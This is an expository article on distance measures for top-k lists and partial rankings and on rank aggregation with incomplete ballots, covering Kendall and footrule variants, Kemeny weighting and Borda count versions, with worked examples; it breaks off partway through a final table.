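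The places enter with a minus sign because an unshared item adds more to the distance when it is nearer the top of its list. If item 1 were fourth on its list instead of first, it would no longer be above items 2 and 4, and those two disagreements with 5 4 2 6 would disappear.

### What p = 0 and p = 1/2 measure

The parameter p is easier to understand through completions, which are the full rankings compatible with a list. Over the six items, 1 2 3 4 has two completions, with 5 and 6 added at the end in either order, and 5 4 2 6 has two, with 1 and 3 added in either order. The ordinary Kendall distance applies to completions because they all rank the same items.

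| | 5 4 2 6 1 3 | 5 4 2 6 3 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 2 3 4 5 6 | 10 | 11 |
| 1 2 3 4 6 5 | 11 | 12 |

The smallest of the four distances is 10, which equals $K^{(0)}$. The minimum always equals $K^{(0)}$, because the lists already fix the order of every pair in the first three cases. Only the order of the special pairs depends on the completions, and these pairs all agree if each list's missing items are added in the order they have in the other list. Fagin and colleagues call p = 0 the optimistic approach, since it penalizes only disagreements that follow from the lists.

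The average of the four distances is 11, the value of $K^{(1/2)}$. Each special pair is ordered in only one list. Half the completions of the other list reverse that order, because swapping the two items turns a completion that reverses it into one that keeps it, and vice versa. If all completions are equally likely, each special pair adds half a reversal on average.

The *Hausdorff distance* measures the worst case instead of the average. An opponent completes one of the lists, and a second player then completes the other to make the two as close as possible. The Hausdorff distance is the larger of the two outcomes, depending on which list the opponent completes. An opponent who completes 1 2 3 4 will put 6 above 5, reversing their order on 5 4 2 6. The second player cannot change that pair but can put 1 above 3 to match 1 2 3 4, so the distance is 11. It is also 11 if the opponent completes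 5 4 2 6. For top-k lists of equal length, the Hausdorff distance always equals $K^{(1/2)}$. The opponent reverses all the special pairs missing from one list, and the second player matches all those missing from the other. Lists of the same length have the same number of unshared items, and therefore of special pairs, so exactly half of all special pairs end up reversed.

With p = 1, the distance is the largest that any completions can produce, which is 12 here. Increasing p therefore moves from the most favourable assumption about the missing items to the least favourable.

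### Counting places instead of pairs

*Spearman's footrule* measures the distance between two complete rankings by adding up how many places each item moves from one to the other. To apply it to top-k lists, Fagin and colleagues place every item missing from a list at the same fixed location ℓ, which must be greater than k. The natural choice is k + 1.

If each item missing from a list is put in place 5, the distance between the lists 1 2 3 4 and 5 4 2 6 is 14. Item 1 moves four places, item 2 one, item 3 two, item 4 two, item 5 four and item 6 one.

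Completing the lists is an alternative to choosing a location. Every completion of these two lists gives a footrule distance of 16, so the minimum, the average and the Hausdorff distance are all 16. A completion always puts a missing item below its place on the list that contains it, so the item's movement is the lower place minus the higher one. Items 1 and 3 occupy places 5 and 6 in any completion of 5 4 2 6, and swapping them does not change the sum of their movements. Putting every missing item at 5.5, the average of those places, also gives 16. Unlike a fixed location, this average depends on how many items the two lists share.

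### A detour shorter than the direct route

A distance is a *metric* if it is never negative, is the same in both directions, is zero only between identical objects, and satisfies the *triangle inequality*, which requires that going from A to C through B never be shorter than going directly. $K^{(p)}$ violates the triangle inequality for every value of p, and there are counterexamples with just three lists of two items.

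| Lists compared | Disagreements | $K^{(p)}$ | Footrule, missing items in place 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 2 and 1 3 | 2 against 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 3 and 3 4 | 1 against 3, 1 against 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 2 and 3 4 | four cross pairs, two special pairs | 4 + 2p | 6 |

The distances through the list 1 3 add up to 3, while the direct distance is at least 4, so the triangle inequality fails. The footrule with a fixed location always satisfies the triangle inequality, because it assigns each list one set of positions, whatever list it is compared with, and adds up the differences between positions.

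$K^{(p)}$ violates the triangle inequality because the set of items it compares changes from one pair of lists to another. Item 4 is on neither 1 2 nor 1 3, so it doesn't affect the distance between them, but it does affect their distances to 3 4. The distance from 1 2 to 3 4 therefore includes penalties for pairs that are left out of one of the two distances through 1 3. The footrule over completions also violates the inequality, with a distance of 8 from 1 2 to 3 4 but distances of 2 and 4 through 1 3, because the location of a missing item depends on how many items the lists share.

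The failure matters in practice because a metric limits the distance from A to C once the distances from A to B and from B to C are known. Fagin and colleagues showed that $K^{(p)}$ satisfies a weaker limit. For any chain of lists from A to C, the direct distance is at most c times the total length of the chain, where the constant c does not depend on k. They call a distance with this property a *near metric*. For p = 0, their bounds imply that c = 4 is enough, and they note that the bounds are not tight. In the example, the direct distance is only a third longer than the detour.

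The inequality has to cover chains of any length, not just single detours. With squared differences between numbers from 0 to 1, one intermediate stop never cuts the total below half the direct distance, but going from 0 to 1 in n equal steps gives a total of n times 1/n², or 1/n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. Fagin and colleagues proved that the inequality for chains holds exactly when the distance stays within constant factors of some metric. To show that the inequality implies such a metric exists, they define a new distance between two lists as the smallest total distance along any chain connecting them. This new distance is a metric, never exceeds the original, and by the relaxed inequality is always at least 1/c of it.

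### What equivalence does and does not license

Two distances are *equivalent* if each is at most a constant multiple of the other for all pairs of lists, with constants that do not depend on k. For complete rankings, Diaconis and Graham proved in 1977 that the footrule is at least as large as the Kendall distance and at most twice as large. The upper limit holds because each swap of neighbours moves two items by one place each. Fagin and colleagues extended the result to top-k lists. The footrule over completions lies between one and two times $K^{(0)}$, and also between one and two times the footrule with missing items in place k + 1. Raising p from 0 to 1/2 increases $K^{(p)}$ by at most half, and raising p from 0 to 1 at most doubles it.

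These measures therefore agree on which lists are very close, up to a factor that does not grow with the length of the lists. A consensus that is nearly optimal under one measure is also within a constant factor of optimal under the others, and fast approximation algorithms rely on this. Fagin and colleagues concluded that a user needs to choose only the class of equivalent measures, not a particular measure within it.

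That advice goes too far when deciding which of two lists is closer to a third. If the reference list is 1 2 3, the list 1 4 5 keeps only the top item, while 4 2 3 replaces only the top item.

| Measure | Distance from 1 2 3 to 1 4 5 | Distance from 1 2 3 to 4 2 3 | Closer list |
|---|---|---|---|
| $K^{(0)}$ | 4 | 5 | 1 4 5 |
| $K^{(1/2)}$ | 5 | 5 | tie |
| $K^{(1)}$ | 6 | 5 | 4 2 3 |
| Footrule, missing items in place 4 | 6 | 6 | tie |
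| Footrule over completions | 8 | 6 | 4 2 3 |

All five measures belong to the same class but give three different results. A constant factor of 2 is small for a theorem about lists of any length, but larger than most of the differences a user wants to judge.

The footrule distance also depends on the location ℓ, the place assigned to missing items. Moving it from ℓ to a larger ℓ′ can multiply the distance by up to (ℓ′ − k)/(ℓ − k), a factor that can grow with k unless both locations stay a fixed distance beyond the end of the list. For example, if two lists match except for their last items, their distance is 2 when missing items go in place k + 1, but 2k when they go in place 2k. That is 2 against 20 for top-10 lists, and 2 against 200 for top-100 lists.

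Fagin and colleagues compared distance measures on top-10 lists drawn from 20 items. For each pair of measures, they calculated how uncertain a list's distance from a fixed list remains under one measure when its distance under the other is known. This uncertainty is measured on a scale from 0 to 2 decimal digits, where 1 means roughly that only the leading digit is predictable. It was 0.35 to 0.62 digits between versions of the Kendall distance with p at 0, 1/2 and 1, and 0.65 to 0.89 between those versions and the two footrules. The choice between the Kendall distance and a footrule therefore matters more than the choice of p, although neither is negligible.

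One of their criteria does help in choosing p. It says that the distance between a list and its reversal should be about half the distance between two lists with no item in common. For top-10 lists, the first distance is 45 whatever p is, while the second is 100 + 90p. The reversal is therefore at 45% of the maximum distance for p = 0, 31% for p = 1/2 and 24% for p = 1, so the criterion favours p = 0. A user who cares more about which items make the list than about their order could reasonably prefer a higher p.

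The 2003 article compared the top 50 results of seven search engines on 750 queries from real users. It used $K^{(0)}$, which it described as an arbitrary choice. On a scale from 0 for identical lists to 1 for disjoint ones, AOL Search and MSN Search were closest, at 0.279, and AltaVista and HotBot were farthest apart, at 0.938. AOL and MSN competed, but both bought data from Inktomi.

### Bucket orders over a fixed set

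The triangle inequality can be restored if all the lists rank the same known set of items. Each top-k list then becomes a bucket order, as under the tied-last convention. Fagin and colleagues developed distances for bucket orders in *Comparing and aggregating rankings with ties* (2004) and a 2006 journal article. They were motivated by databases, where sorting a catalogue by a field with few distinct values, such as a hotel's star rating, produces many ties.

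The distance for bucket orders adds 1 for each pair of items that the two rankings put in opposite order, p for each pair tied in only one ranking, and 0 for any other pair. It is a metric when p is between 1/2 and 1, and a near metric when p is above 0 but below 1/2. At p = 0 it is not a distance, as *Kendall Tau Sequence Distance* (2019) notes in its account of the 2006 article.

The threshold comes from applying the triangle inequality to a single pair. A ranking can put x above y, tie them, or put y above x. The two strict orders are at distance 1 from each other and distance p from the tie, so the triangle inequality holds for the pair only if 2p is at least 1. If it holds for every pair, it holds for the sum over all pairs. At p = 0, a ranking that ties x and y is at distance 0 from one that differs only in putting x above y.

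Summing over the pairs this way works only if all three comparisons cover the same pairs, which is why the set must be fixed. The three short lists from the counterexample show the effect of fixing it once each list ranks all of items 1, 2, 3 and 4.

| Lists compared | Only items on either list | Fixed set of four items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 2 and 1 3 | 1 | 1 + 2p |
| 1 3 and 3 4 | 2 | 2 + 2p |
| 1 2 and 3 4 | 4 + 2p | 4 + 2p |

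With the fixed set, the comparison of 1 2 with 1 3 includes item 4. Item 2 is above item 4 in the first list and tied with it in the second, and the reverse holds for item 3, which adds 2p. The detour now has length 3 + 4p, which is at least as long as the direct route exactly when p is at least 1/2.

A drawback of using a fixed set is that the distance depends on the size of the set. Each item that neither list contains adds 2p for every item by which a list differs from the other. With p = 1/2, the lists 1 2 3 4 and 5 4 2 6 are 11 apart over their own six items and 199 apart over a set of 100. The list 1 2 3 4 and its reversal are 6 apart in both settings. In a large set, the distance therefore mostly counts unshared items, and the order within the lists hardly affects it. Critchlow's Hausdorff distance, which he defined over a fixed set, has the same property. This is a good reason to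 give up the triangle inequality when comparing web search results, but in an election with nine candidates the set is known and ballots can be compared with a metric.

*Metric geometry for ranking-based voting* (Duchin and Tapp, 2026) describes the distance with p = 1/2 geometrically for elections. Each ballot becomes a point with one coordinate per pair of candidates. The coordinate is +1 if the ballot ranks the alphabetically earlier candidate higher, −1 if it ranks that candidate lower, and 0 if it ties them. The distance between two ballots is half the sum of the absolute differences between their coordinates, so a reversed pair adds 1 and a pair tied on only one ballot adds 1/2. This is half the Manhattan distance between the points, so it satisfies the triangle inequality.

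They also describe the same distance as the smallest total weight of small changes that turn one ballot into another. Swapping two neighbours has weight 1. Adding a candidate at the end of a ballot, or removing the last one, has weight 1/2 for every other candidate left off, since each of those pairs changes between a tie and an order. With six candidates, extending A B to A B C has weight 1.5. Turning A B C D into D C B A by swaps alone has a total weight of 6. The total is 14 if the ballot is instead shortened to A, extended to A D, swapped to D A, shortened to D and then rebuilt as D C B A.

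When the candidate set is fixed, the footrule again requires a choice of where to place unlisted candidates. Duchin and Tapp compare two conventions, one that puts them all in last place and one that gives each the average of the remaining places. For the ballots A B D F and B C A among six candidates, the footrule distance is 12 under the last-place convention and 10 under the averaging convention. The footrule is a metric under both, but Duchin and Tapp can build it from their small changes to ballots only under the last-place convention.

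Bucket orders also separate two distances that coincide for top-k lists of equal length. Bansal and Fernández-Baca (2008), in *Computing Distances Between Partial Rankings*, write the Kendall distance with penalty and the Hausdorff distance in the same terms:

$$K^{(p)}=D+p\,(R_1+R_2),\qquad K_{\text{Haus}}=D+\max(R_1,R_2)$$

D is the number of pairs in opposite order, $R_1$ the number that only the first ranking ties, and $R_2$ the number that only the second ties. $K^{(1/2)}$ and the Hausdorff distance are equal if $R_1=R_2$, and otherwise the Hausdorff distance is larger. For example, the top-1 list *a* over four items and the complete ranking *a b c d* have no pairs in opposite order and three pairs that only the short list ties. $K^{(1/2)}$ counts each of these three as half a reversal, for a distance of 1.5, while the Hausdorff distance counts each as a full reversal, for a distance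 of 3. *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis* (2023) uses a version of the Hausdorff distance that averages the two directed distances instead of taking the larger, and this average equals $K^{(1/2)}$ for every pair of bucket orders.

### The penalty as a setting

The Kemeny distance counts a tie as half a reversal, so it is the case p = 1/2. *A Post-Processing Approach to Fairness in Tie-Aware Rankings* (Nigam, Springael and Sörensen, 2026) uses p = 1, following earlier work on consensus rankings with ties in biology and computer science. Both values give a metric on bucket orders, but Romano and colleagues point out that methods with p = 1 solve a different problem from Kemeny's, even though the literature often gives both the same name.

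Suppose that four of ten judges prefer *a* to *b*, three prefer *b* to *a*, and three tie them. A consensus that ties the two items has a total distance of 7p from the judges' rankings, because each of the seven judges who gave an order adds p. A consensus with *a* above *b* has a total distance of 3 + 3p, for three reversals and three ties. The tie has the smaller distance if p is below 3/4, so the Kemeny rule ties the items and the rule with p = 1 puts *a* first. With p = 1, a tie in the consensus counts as a full disagreement with every judge who expressed a preference.

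A penalty p below 1/2 favors ties. Romano and colleagues mention 100 judges, of whom 51 prefer *a* to *b* and 49 prefer *b* to *a*. With p = 1/2, the Kemeny rule puts *a* first, because that order has a total penalty of 49 and a tie has 50. With p = 0.4, the tie's total penalty would drop to 40 and it would win, although no judge reported a tie. A user who wants near-even votes to produce ties can lower p, but the distance then violates the triangle inequality.

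Akbari and Escobedo (2023), in *Beyond kemeny rank aggregation*, treat the penalty as a parameter of the aggregation rule, with Kemeny's rule as a special case, and adapt exact and heuristic methods to the whole family. Akbari (2022), in *Advances at the Interface of Combinatorial Optimization and Computations Social Choice*, distinguishes a *full rank reversal*, in which two rankings put a pair in opposite order, from a *partial rank reversal*, in which only one of them ties the pair. A candidate consensus's score is the number of its full reversals plus p times the number of its partial ones, summed over the judges. The score is linear in p, and the best consensus is the candidate with the lowest score at the chosen p. As p increases, the best consensus changes only where two candidates' scores are equal, and each new one has fewer partial reversals and more full ones. In the example with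 ten judges, the change occurs at p = 3/4, where three full reversals replace four partial ones.

The lines also show that p has no effect on which consensus is best if the consensus has to be a strict ranking of a fixed set. Every pair that a judge ties then costs p, whichever way the consensus orders it, so changing p changes the cost of every candidate by the same amount. The penalty can change the result only if the consensus may contain ties, and a top-k list over a fixed set always does when it leaves out at least two items. For example, Akbari's dissertation constructs consensus top-100 lists of American universities from four published rankings for each year from 2020 to 2022. It reports the full and partial reversals between each published ranking and the consensus separately, so a reader can recalculate the distances with another penalty.

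## How much a short list counts against a long one

The Kendall distance is a sum over pairs, so a judge who orders more pairs has more effect on the total that the Kemeny rule minimises. Under the missing convention, which ignores every pair with an unranked item, a judge who ranks ten items supplies 45 pairs and a judge who ranks three supplies 3. If every pair counts equally, the longer list has fifteen times the weight, although nobody chose that weighting.

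The gap depends on the convention for unlisted items. For a top-3 list out of ten, the open tail adds the 21 pairs of one listed and one unlisted item, so the short list covers 24 pairs against the full list's 45. Under tied last, every list has an entry for all 45 pairs, so there is no gap.

On a pair that both judges ordered, each has one vote, however much longer one list is than the other. The judge with the longer list has extra influence when the rule has to trade one pair against another, as it must in a majority cycle.

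### Nine judges, two consensus rankings

Suppose four judges list *a b*, three list *b c*, and two list *c b a*, with unranked items treated as missing. If every pair counts equally, *a* has a 4–2 majority over *b*, *b* a 3–2 majority over *c*, and *c* a 2–0 majority over *a*. Counting by judge instead means dividing each judge's disagreements by the number of pairs on that judge's list. Each pair from a three-item list then counts 1/3, and the majorities become 4 to 2/3, 3 to 2/3 and 2/3 to 0.

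| Possible consensus | Total, one unit per pair | Total, one unit per judge |
|---|---|---|
| *a b c* | 6 | 2 |
| *a c b* | 7 | 4⅓ |
| *b a c* | 8 | 5⅓ |
| *b c a* | 6 | 4⅔ |
| *c a b* | 5 | 3⅔ |
| *c b a* | 7 | 7 |

The cycle is the same under both methods, and each method overrides its smallest margin. Counting by pair makes the margin of *b* over *c* the smallest, so the consensus is *c a b*. Counting by judge makes the margin of *c* over *a* the smallest, so the consensus is *a b c*. The margin of *c* over *a* comes entirely from the two long lists. Seven of the nine judges agree completely with *a b c*, yet counting by pair puts *c* first.

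### One unit per judge

Moreno-Centeno and Escobedo (2016), in *Axiomatic aggregation of incomplete rankings*, proposed a distance that counts by judge. Let m be the number of items that two rankings have in common, and let D be the Kemeny–Snell distance over those items. The *normalized distance* is

$$d=\frac{D}{m(m-1)/2}$$

and it is 0 if the rankings share fewer than two items. The reason for dividing is that D can grow roughly with the square of the number of items, so the distances to long lists would otherwise dominate the sum, as Escobedo, Moreno-Centeno and Yasmin (2022), in *An axiomatic distance methodology for aggregating multimodal evaluations*, explain.

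Moreno-Centeno and Escobedo proved that exactly one distance satisfies their axioms. There are seven:

1. Only the items that both rankings include affect the distance.
2. The distance is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the rankings agree on all those items.
3. It is the same in both directions.
4. It satisfies the triangle inequality over the items that all three rankings include, with equality only when the middle ranking lies between the other two.
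5. Renaming the items leaves it unchanged.
6. If two rankings differ only within a block of items at the top or bottom, the distance depends only on that block.
7. It never exceeds 1, and it equals 1 only when one ranking reverses the other.

The triangle inequality needs its restriction because lists with nothing in common are at distance 0. The lists *a b* and *b a* are at distance 1 from each other, but each is at distance 0 from *c d*, so the distances through *c d* add up to 0.

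Only the seventh axiom rules out counting by pair, since D without the division satisfies the other six. The seventh also means that the sixth has to apply to the count of reversals before the division. For example, the rankings *a b c d* and *b a c d* differ only in the block *a b*. On that block alone they are reversals of each other, at distance 1, but over all four items the formula gives 1/6.

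Escobedo and colleagues reached the same measure through correlation. Emond and Mason's coefficient divides by the number of pairs among all the items, so a list of three items out of ten has a correlation of only 1/15 with itself. Dividing instead by the number of pairs that the two rankings share makes this correlation 1. The corrected coefficient equals 1 − 2d, where d is the normalized distance, so the consensus with the highest total correlation also has the smallest total normalized distance.

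Counting by judge needs no new procedure. The consensus ranks every item, so the items it shares with a judge are the items on that judge's list. Each judge's divisor is therefore the same for every candidate consensus, and dividing by it amounts to weighting that judge's contributions to the pairwise table.

Escobedo and colleagues use an example with ten judges and five items to show the danger of counting by pair. Three judges list 1 2, two list 2 3, two list 3 4, two list 4 5, and the tenth ties all five. The ranking 1 2 3 4 5 agrees with the first nine judges and contradicts the tenth by half a reversal on each of ten pairs, a total of 5. Tying all five items contradicts each of the nine short lists by half a reversal, a total of 4.5, so counting by pair gives the tenth judge's ranking. Counting by judge gives 1 2 3 4 5 a total of 0.5 and the tie 4.5, so 1 2 3 4 5 wins.

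They also simulated panels of 50 judges. Most judges were experts who ranked 3–6 items in roughly the true order, and a minority of 5% to 20% ranked items in roughly the reverse order. As the minority's lists grew from 3–6 items to 6–9, the correlation between the consensus counted by pair and the true order fell as low as 0.65. Counting by judge was much less affected. When the minority answered almost at random, both methods stayed close to the true order.

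The simulations show that counting by pair is vulnerable to a determined group with long lists, but not that it is worse in general, because they gave the longest lists to the judges who were wrong. If the best-informed judges wrote the longest lists, dividing by length would discount the best evidence.

In some simulations with 12 items, counting by pair left an average of 42.2 rankings tied for best, while counting by judge never left more than about two. Counting by pair compares whole numbers of judges, which are often equal, while counting by judge compares sums of fractions such as 1/3, 1/10 and 1/15, which seldom are. Having fewer ties makes counting by judge more convenient, but it does not make its answer more accurate.

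### Two principles that fix the weight

Counting by pair and counting by judge are two of many possible weightings. Terzopoulou and Endriss's *Aggregating Incomplete Pairwise Preferences by Weight* (2019) allows the weight of each comparison to be any positive function of the number of comparisons on the ballot. A ballot can be any set of pairwise preferences without a cycle, so a judge can prefer a news app to a social network and the social network to an e-mail app without comparing the news app with the e-mail app. The rule returns the ranking that agrees with the greatest total weight of comparisons. If every ballot is complete, all the weights are equal and the rule is Kemeny's.

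The motivating example is peer grading, where one student ranks three of twenty submissions, giving 3 pairwise comparisons, and another ranks all twenty, giving 190. Terzopoulou and Endriss show that two simple principles each allow only one weight, and that the two weights differ.

*Restricted majoritarianism* requires the consensus to rank two items, *a* and *b*, as the majority does when no judge compares either of them with any third item. This is a very weak requirement, because such a pair cannot be part of a cycle, but it forces ballots of every size to have the same weight.

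To see why, let $w_{10}$ be the weight of each comparison on a ballot with ten comparisons, and $w_3$ the weight of each on a ballot with three. Suppose 50 judges each submit ten comparisons, including *a* over *b*, and 51 each submit three, including *b* over *a*. All their other comparisons concern other items. The majority prefers *b*, so 50 $w_{10}$ must be less than 51 $w_3$, and $w_{10}$ must therefore be less than 2% larger than $w_3$. With 500 judges against 501, the limit is 0.2%, and it shrinks towards zero as the panel grows. Swapping the ballot sizes shows that $w_3$ cannot exceed $w_{10}$ either.

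*Splitting* requires that the outcome stay the same if judges whose ballots are compatible and do not overlap all submit the combined ballot instead of their own. Council members could then send one messenger to vote on behalf of all of them, and nobody would gain from a pact to support each other's causes.

Suppose four judges submit one comparison each. One submits *a* over *b*, and the other three submit *b* over *a*, *c* over *d* and *e* over *f* respectively, so *a* and *b* are tied. Now suppose those three agree that each will submit all three comparisons. If $w_k$ is the weight of each comparison on a ballot of $k$ comparisons, *b* over *a* now has weight $3w_3$, against $w_1$ for *a* over *b*, so the tie holds only if $3w_3 = w_1$. With equal weights, the pact would triple its members' support on every issue. By the same argument, a pact of any size leaves the outcome unchanged only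 if the weight of a comparison is inversely proportional to the number of comparisons on the ballot.

This argument works for pacts between judges with ballots of equal size. It fails if one partner brings one comparison and the other brings two. Under inverse weights, combining their ballots lowers the total weight of the first partner's comparison from 1 to 2/3 and raises the weight of each of the other two from 1/2 to 2/3. Terzopoulou and Endriss prove that no weight function satisfies splitting for every kind of pact.

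For strict lists, these two weights are the ones already in dispute. Equal weights give every pair the same weight, and inverse weights give every judge the same total weight, as the normalized distance does. No rule of this family satisfies both principles, whether the output is a ranking, a single winner or a committee. A compromise, such as dividing by the number of items instead of pairs, satisfies neither, because each principle allows only one weight function, up to scale.

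Inverse weights have a drawback that the nine-judge example does not show. Suppose three judges rank *a b c* and two list only *b a*. Counted by pair, *a* beats *b* by 3–2 and the consensus is *a b c*. Counted by judge, each vote for *a* over *b* weighs only 1/3, because those judges also ranked *c*, while each vote for *b* over *a* weighs 1. So *b* beats *a* by 2–1 and the consensus is *b a c*.

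Whether to count by judge or by pair depends on why the judges have a say. Shareholders or member states may each be entitled to an equal share of the decision, which counting by judge gives them. Reviewers are consulted for their knowledge of the proposals, and a reviewer who has compared ten knows more than one who has compared three. Counting by pair is therefore the better starting point for reviewers, although the 45 comparisons in one reviewer's list of ten share that person's biases and are worth less than 45 by different people.

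### Borda points for a list that stops early

The Borda rule raises the same problem in another form. A complete list of five items gives them 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points in order. The top-2 list *b d* should clearly give 4 points to *b* and 3 to *d*, but the points for the other three items are open to choice.

| Version | *b* | *d* | *a*, *c* and *e* each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic: last place | 4 | 3 | 0 |
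| Averaged: mean of the open places | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Optimistic: best open place | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Modified: count up from the end of the list | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The first three names come from Terzopoulou and Endriss (2021), in *The Borda class*. *Controlling Borda Elections by Adding or Deleting either Votes or Candidates* (2024) uses "round up" for the pessimistic version and "round down" for the modified one. The philosopher Michael Dummett proposed the averaged version, and the modified count is associated with Emerson, who wrote about partial voting in 2013.

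The table's four rows describe only three distinct rules. Subtracting 2 from every score in the optimistic row gives the modified row, and subtracting the same number from every item on a ballot cannot change the order of the totals. The optimistic rule, which seems generous to unlisted items, therefore produces the same ranking as the modified rule, which seems harsh to short lists.

The averaged version preserves the link between Borda scores and the pairwise tally if a tie gives each item half a point. On the list *b d*, item *b* beats four others and earns 4 points, and *d* beats three and earns 3. Item *a* loses to both and ties with *c* and *e*, so it earns 1 point. In general, with n items and k of them ranked, each unranked item ties with n − k − 1 others and earns (n − k − 1)/2 points.

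The other versions can also be computed by counting pairs. An item's pessimistic score is the number of items it beats, and its optimistic score is the number that do not beat it. Its averaged score is half the difference between its wins and losses, plus a constant. All three give the same order when the lists are complete, but they can differ when lists are partial, for the same reason that winning votes and margins can.

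Suppose nine judges consider four items. Four judges list only *a*, two list only *b*, two rank *c b d a*, and one ranks *d c b a*.

| Version | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 12 | 11 | 8 | 5 | *a* |
| Averaged | 14 | 15 | 14 | 11 | *b* |
| Optimistic | 16 | 19 | 20 | 17 | *c* |
| Modified | 7 | 10 | 11 | 8 | *c* |

The optimistic version and the modified count are the same rule, so both elect *c*, whose support comes only from complete lists. The pessimistic version elects *a*, the favourite of the judges with the shortest lists. The three distinct rules each elect a different member of a majority cycle, in which *b* beats *a* by 5–4, *a* beats *c* by 4–3 and *c* beats *b* by 3–2.

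### The axioms behind each version

Terzopoulou and Endriss start with rules that award points by position. These are the only rules that meet four conditions: they treat all judges alike, they treat all items alike, they elect exactly the common winners when two groups that have winners in common are combined, and they let enough copies of one group outweigh any other group. *Approximating Voting Rules from Truncated Ballots* (2020) proves the corresponding result for lists of a fixed length.

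Two more conditions lead to what they call the *Borda class*, in which each ranked item earns one point more than the item ranked just below it. Monotonicity requires that if a judge moves a winner above an item that the judge had preferred to it, that winner becomes the only one. *Top-cancellation* requires the rule to treat a group of items alike if every judge ranks the group above everything else and its items tie with one another in every pairwise vote.

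The one-point step follows from comparing a short list with a complete one. Suppose one judge lists *a b* and another ranks *b a c d e*. Both put *a* and *b* on top, and the two items tie 1–1, so they must end up with equal scores. The complete list gives *b* one point more than *a*, so the short list must give *a* one point more than *b*. This argument does not determine the points for *c*, *d* and *e*, and the versions differ only in those points. Each version follows from adding one further axiom.

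The pessimistic version rests on the axiom that an unranked item's score does not depend on how many other items are unranked. Suppose a judge extends a list one item at a time until only *e* is unranked. Item *e* is then last and scores 0, so by the axiom it also scored 0 at every earlier step.

The optimistic version assumes that *a* can break a tie with *b* only by gaining support against *b*. If a judge who lists *a* adds *b* at the end of the list, the judge still prefers *a* to *b*, so a tie between their totals should remain. It remains only if *b* earns the same number of points in the last listed place as it did when unlisted, so an unlisted item must receive the points for the best open place.

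The axiom for the averaged version is *full cancellation*, the condition that if every pair of items is tied, every item wins. Suppose that two judges list only *a*, one ranks *b c a* and one ranks *c b a*. Then *a* ties with *b* and with *c* at 2–2, and *b* ties with *c* at 1–1. The averaged version gives each item 4 points. The pessimistic version gives *a* 4 points and the others 3 each, so it rewards the item that the short lists name. The optimistic version gives *a* 4 points and the others 5 each, so it penalises that item.

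The pessimistic version can elect a *Condorcet loser*, an item that loses to every other in a pairwise vote. In an example by Terzopoulou and Endriss, four of nine judges list only *a*, and five rank all four items with *a* last. Item *a* loses to each of the others by 5–4 but wins with 12 points against 10 for each of them. The averaged version never elects a Condorcet loser, because an item's score increases with the sum of its pairwise margins. That sum is negative for a Condorcet loser, and the sums for all the items add up to zero, so some other item must score higher.

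Terzopoulou and Endriss left the same analysis of the Kemeny rule for future work. In *Voting with Partial Orders*, Endriss and Fioravanti (2024) later applied the approach to rules that count only first places or only last places.

### Should a fuller list earn more?

An intuitive way to measure a ballot's influence is to add up the points it gives out. In *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*, Fox and Bruyns (2025) score five candidates from 5 points down to 1, so a complete ballot gives out 15 points. A ballot with three names gives out 12 if the unlisted candidates get zero, 6 under the modified count and 15 under the averaged one. Fox and Bruyns object to the first two methods because some voters then count for more than others.

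The objection has merit, but a ballot's total points are a poor measure of it, because only the differences between scores affect the result. Adding 2 points to every item turns the modified ballot of 3, 2, 1, 0 and 0 into 5, 4, 3, 2 and 2, which distributes 16 points instead of 6 but has the same effect. The next table shows how far a ballot puts the judge's favourite ahead of the average of the other four items.

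| Items listed, out of five | Pessimistic | Averaged | Optimistic or modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.25 | 2.5 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 2.75 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| 4 or 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Under the averaged version, a judge's favourite gains the same lead whatever the length of the list. If the judge names only one item, the modified count cuts that lead to 40% of its full size, and the pessimistic version raises it to 160%.

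A variant in *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (2026) also favours short lists. It divides each item's place, counted from zero, by the length of the list, and gives unranked items a value of 1. The favourite then leads the other items by 1 on average on a list of one item, but by only 0.5 on a complete list of five.

The case for rewarding fuller lists is that they contain more information, which judges may need a reason to supply. As Fox and Bruyns report, Emerson argues that giving a favourite full points on any ballot encourages voters to name nobody else. If most voters did so, the Borda count would become a vote on first choices. The modified count removes that incentive, since each added name increases the favourite's lead over the items still unlisted.

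The case against the modified count is that judges cannot always produce a long list. The 2021 election for mayor of East Hampton had as many as 66 candidates on the ballot. Under the modified count, a voter who ranked three would have given their favourite 3 points, while a voter who ranked all 66 would have given theirs 66. Fox and Bruyns note that voters under pressure to rank so many candidates may order the lower names arbitrarily, which adds noise to the count.

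The modified count therefore suits a committee choosing among five options that every member has studied. The averaged count is the better default for elections with many candidates, because it neither rewards nor penalizes longer lists.

None of these versions suits judges who saw only some of the items, because they all place unlisted items below listed ones. For that case, Terzopoulou and Endriss define *shortsighted Borda*, which gives an item one point for each item listed below it and gives unlisted items nothing. With the lists *a b c* and *c d*, the modified count gives *a* and *c* 3 points each, while shortsighted Borda gives *a* 2 points and *c* 1, since no judge placed *c* above *a* or *b*.

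Shortsighted Borda counts by pair, so it has the same conflict over list length. The top item on a list of ten gets 9 points, and the top item on a list of three gets 2. Dividing by the number of pairs in each list changes these scores to 0.2 and 0.67, so an item ranked above nine others scores lower than one ranked above two.

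## Weights on pairs of alternatives

Dividing by the length of a list changes how much each comparison on it counts. A weight can also be assigned to a pair of alternatives. When a panel compares two wines, for example, the weight may represent how many tasters prefer the first wine, how strongly a taster prefers it, or how many tastings the result is based on. These are usually called support, intensity and evidence, respectively.

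A margin equals the number of comparisons multiplied by the average preference, so it depends on both how many judges compared the pair and how much they agree. If 500 judges split 260–240, the average preference is 0.04 and the margin is 20. If 8 judges agree unanimously, the average preference is 1 but the margin is 8. The margin is therefore larger for the pair on which opinion is almost evenly divided. Margins also do not measure how strongly each judge prefers one alternative to the other.

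### The weighted majority graph

The margins can be drawn as a graph, with a point for each alternative and an arrow, or *arc*, from x to y whenever more judges prefer x to y than the reverse. The margin is the weight of the arc. Take 100 judges and three alternatives:

| Judges | What they report |
|---|---|
| 40 | *c a b* |
| 15 | *b c a* |
| 33 | *a* and *b* both above *c*, with no comparison of *a* and *b* |
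| 12 | only that *b* is above *c* |

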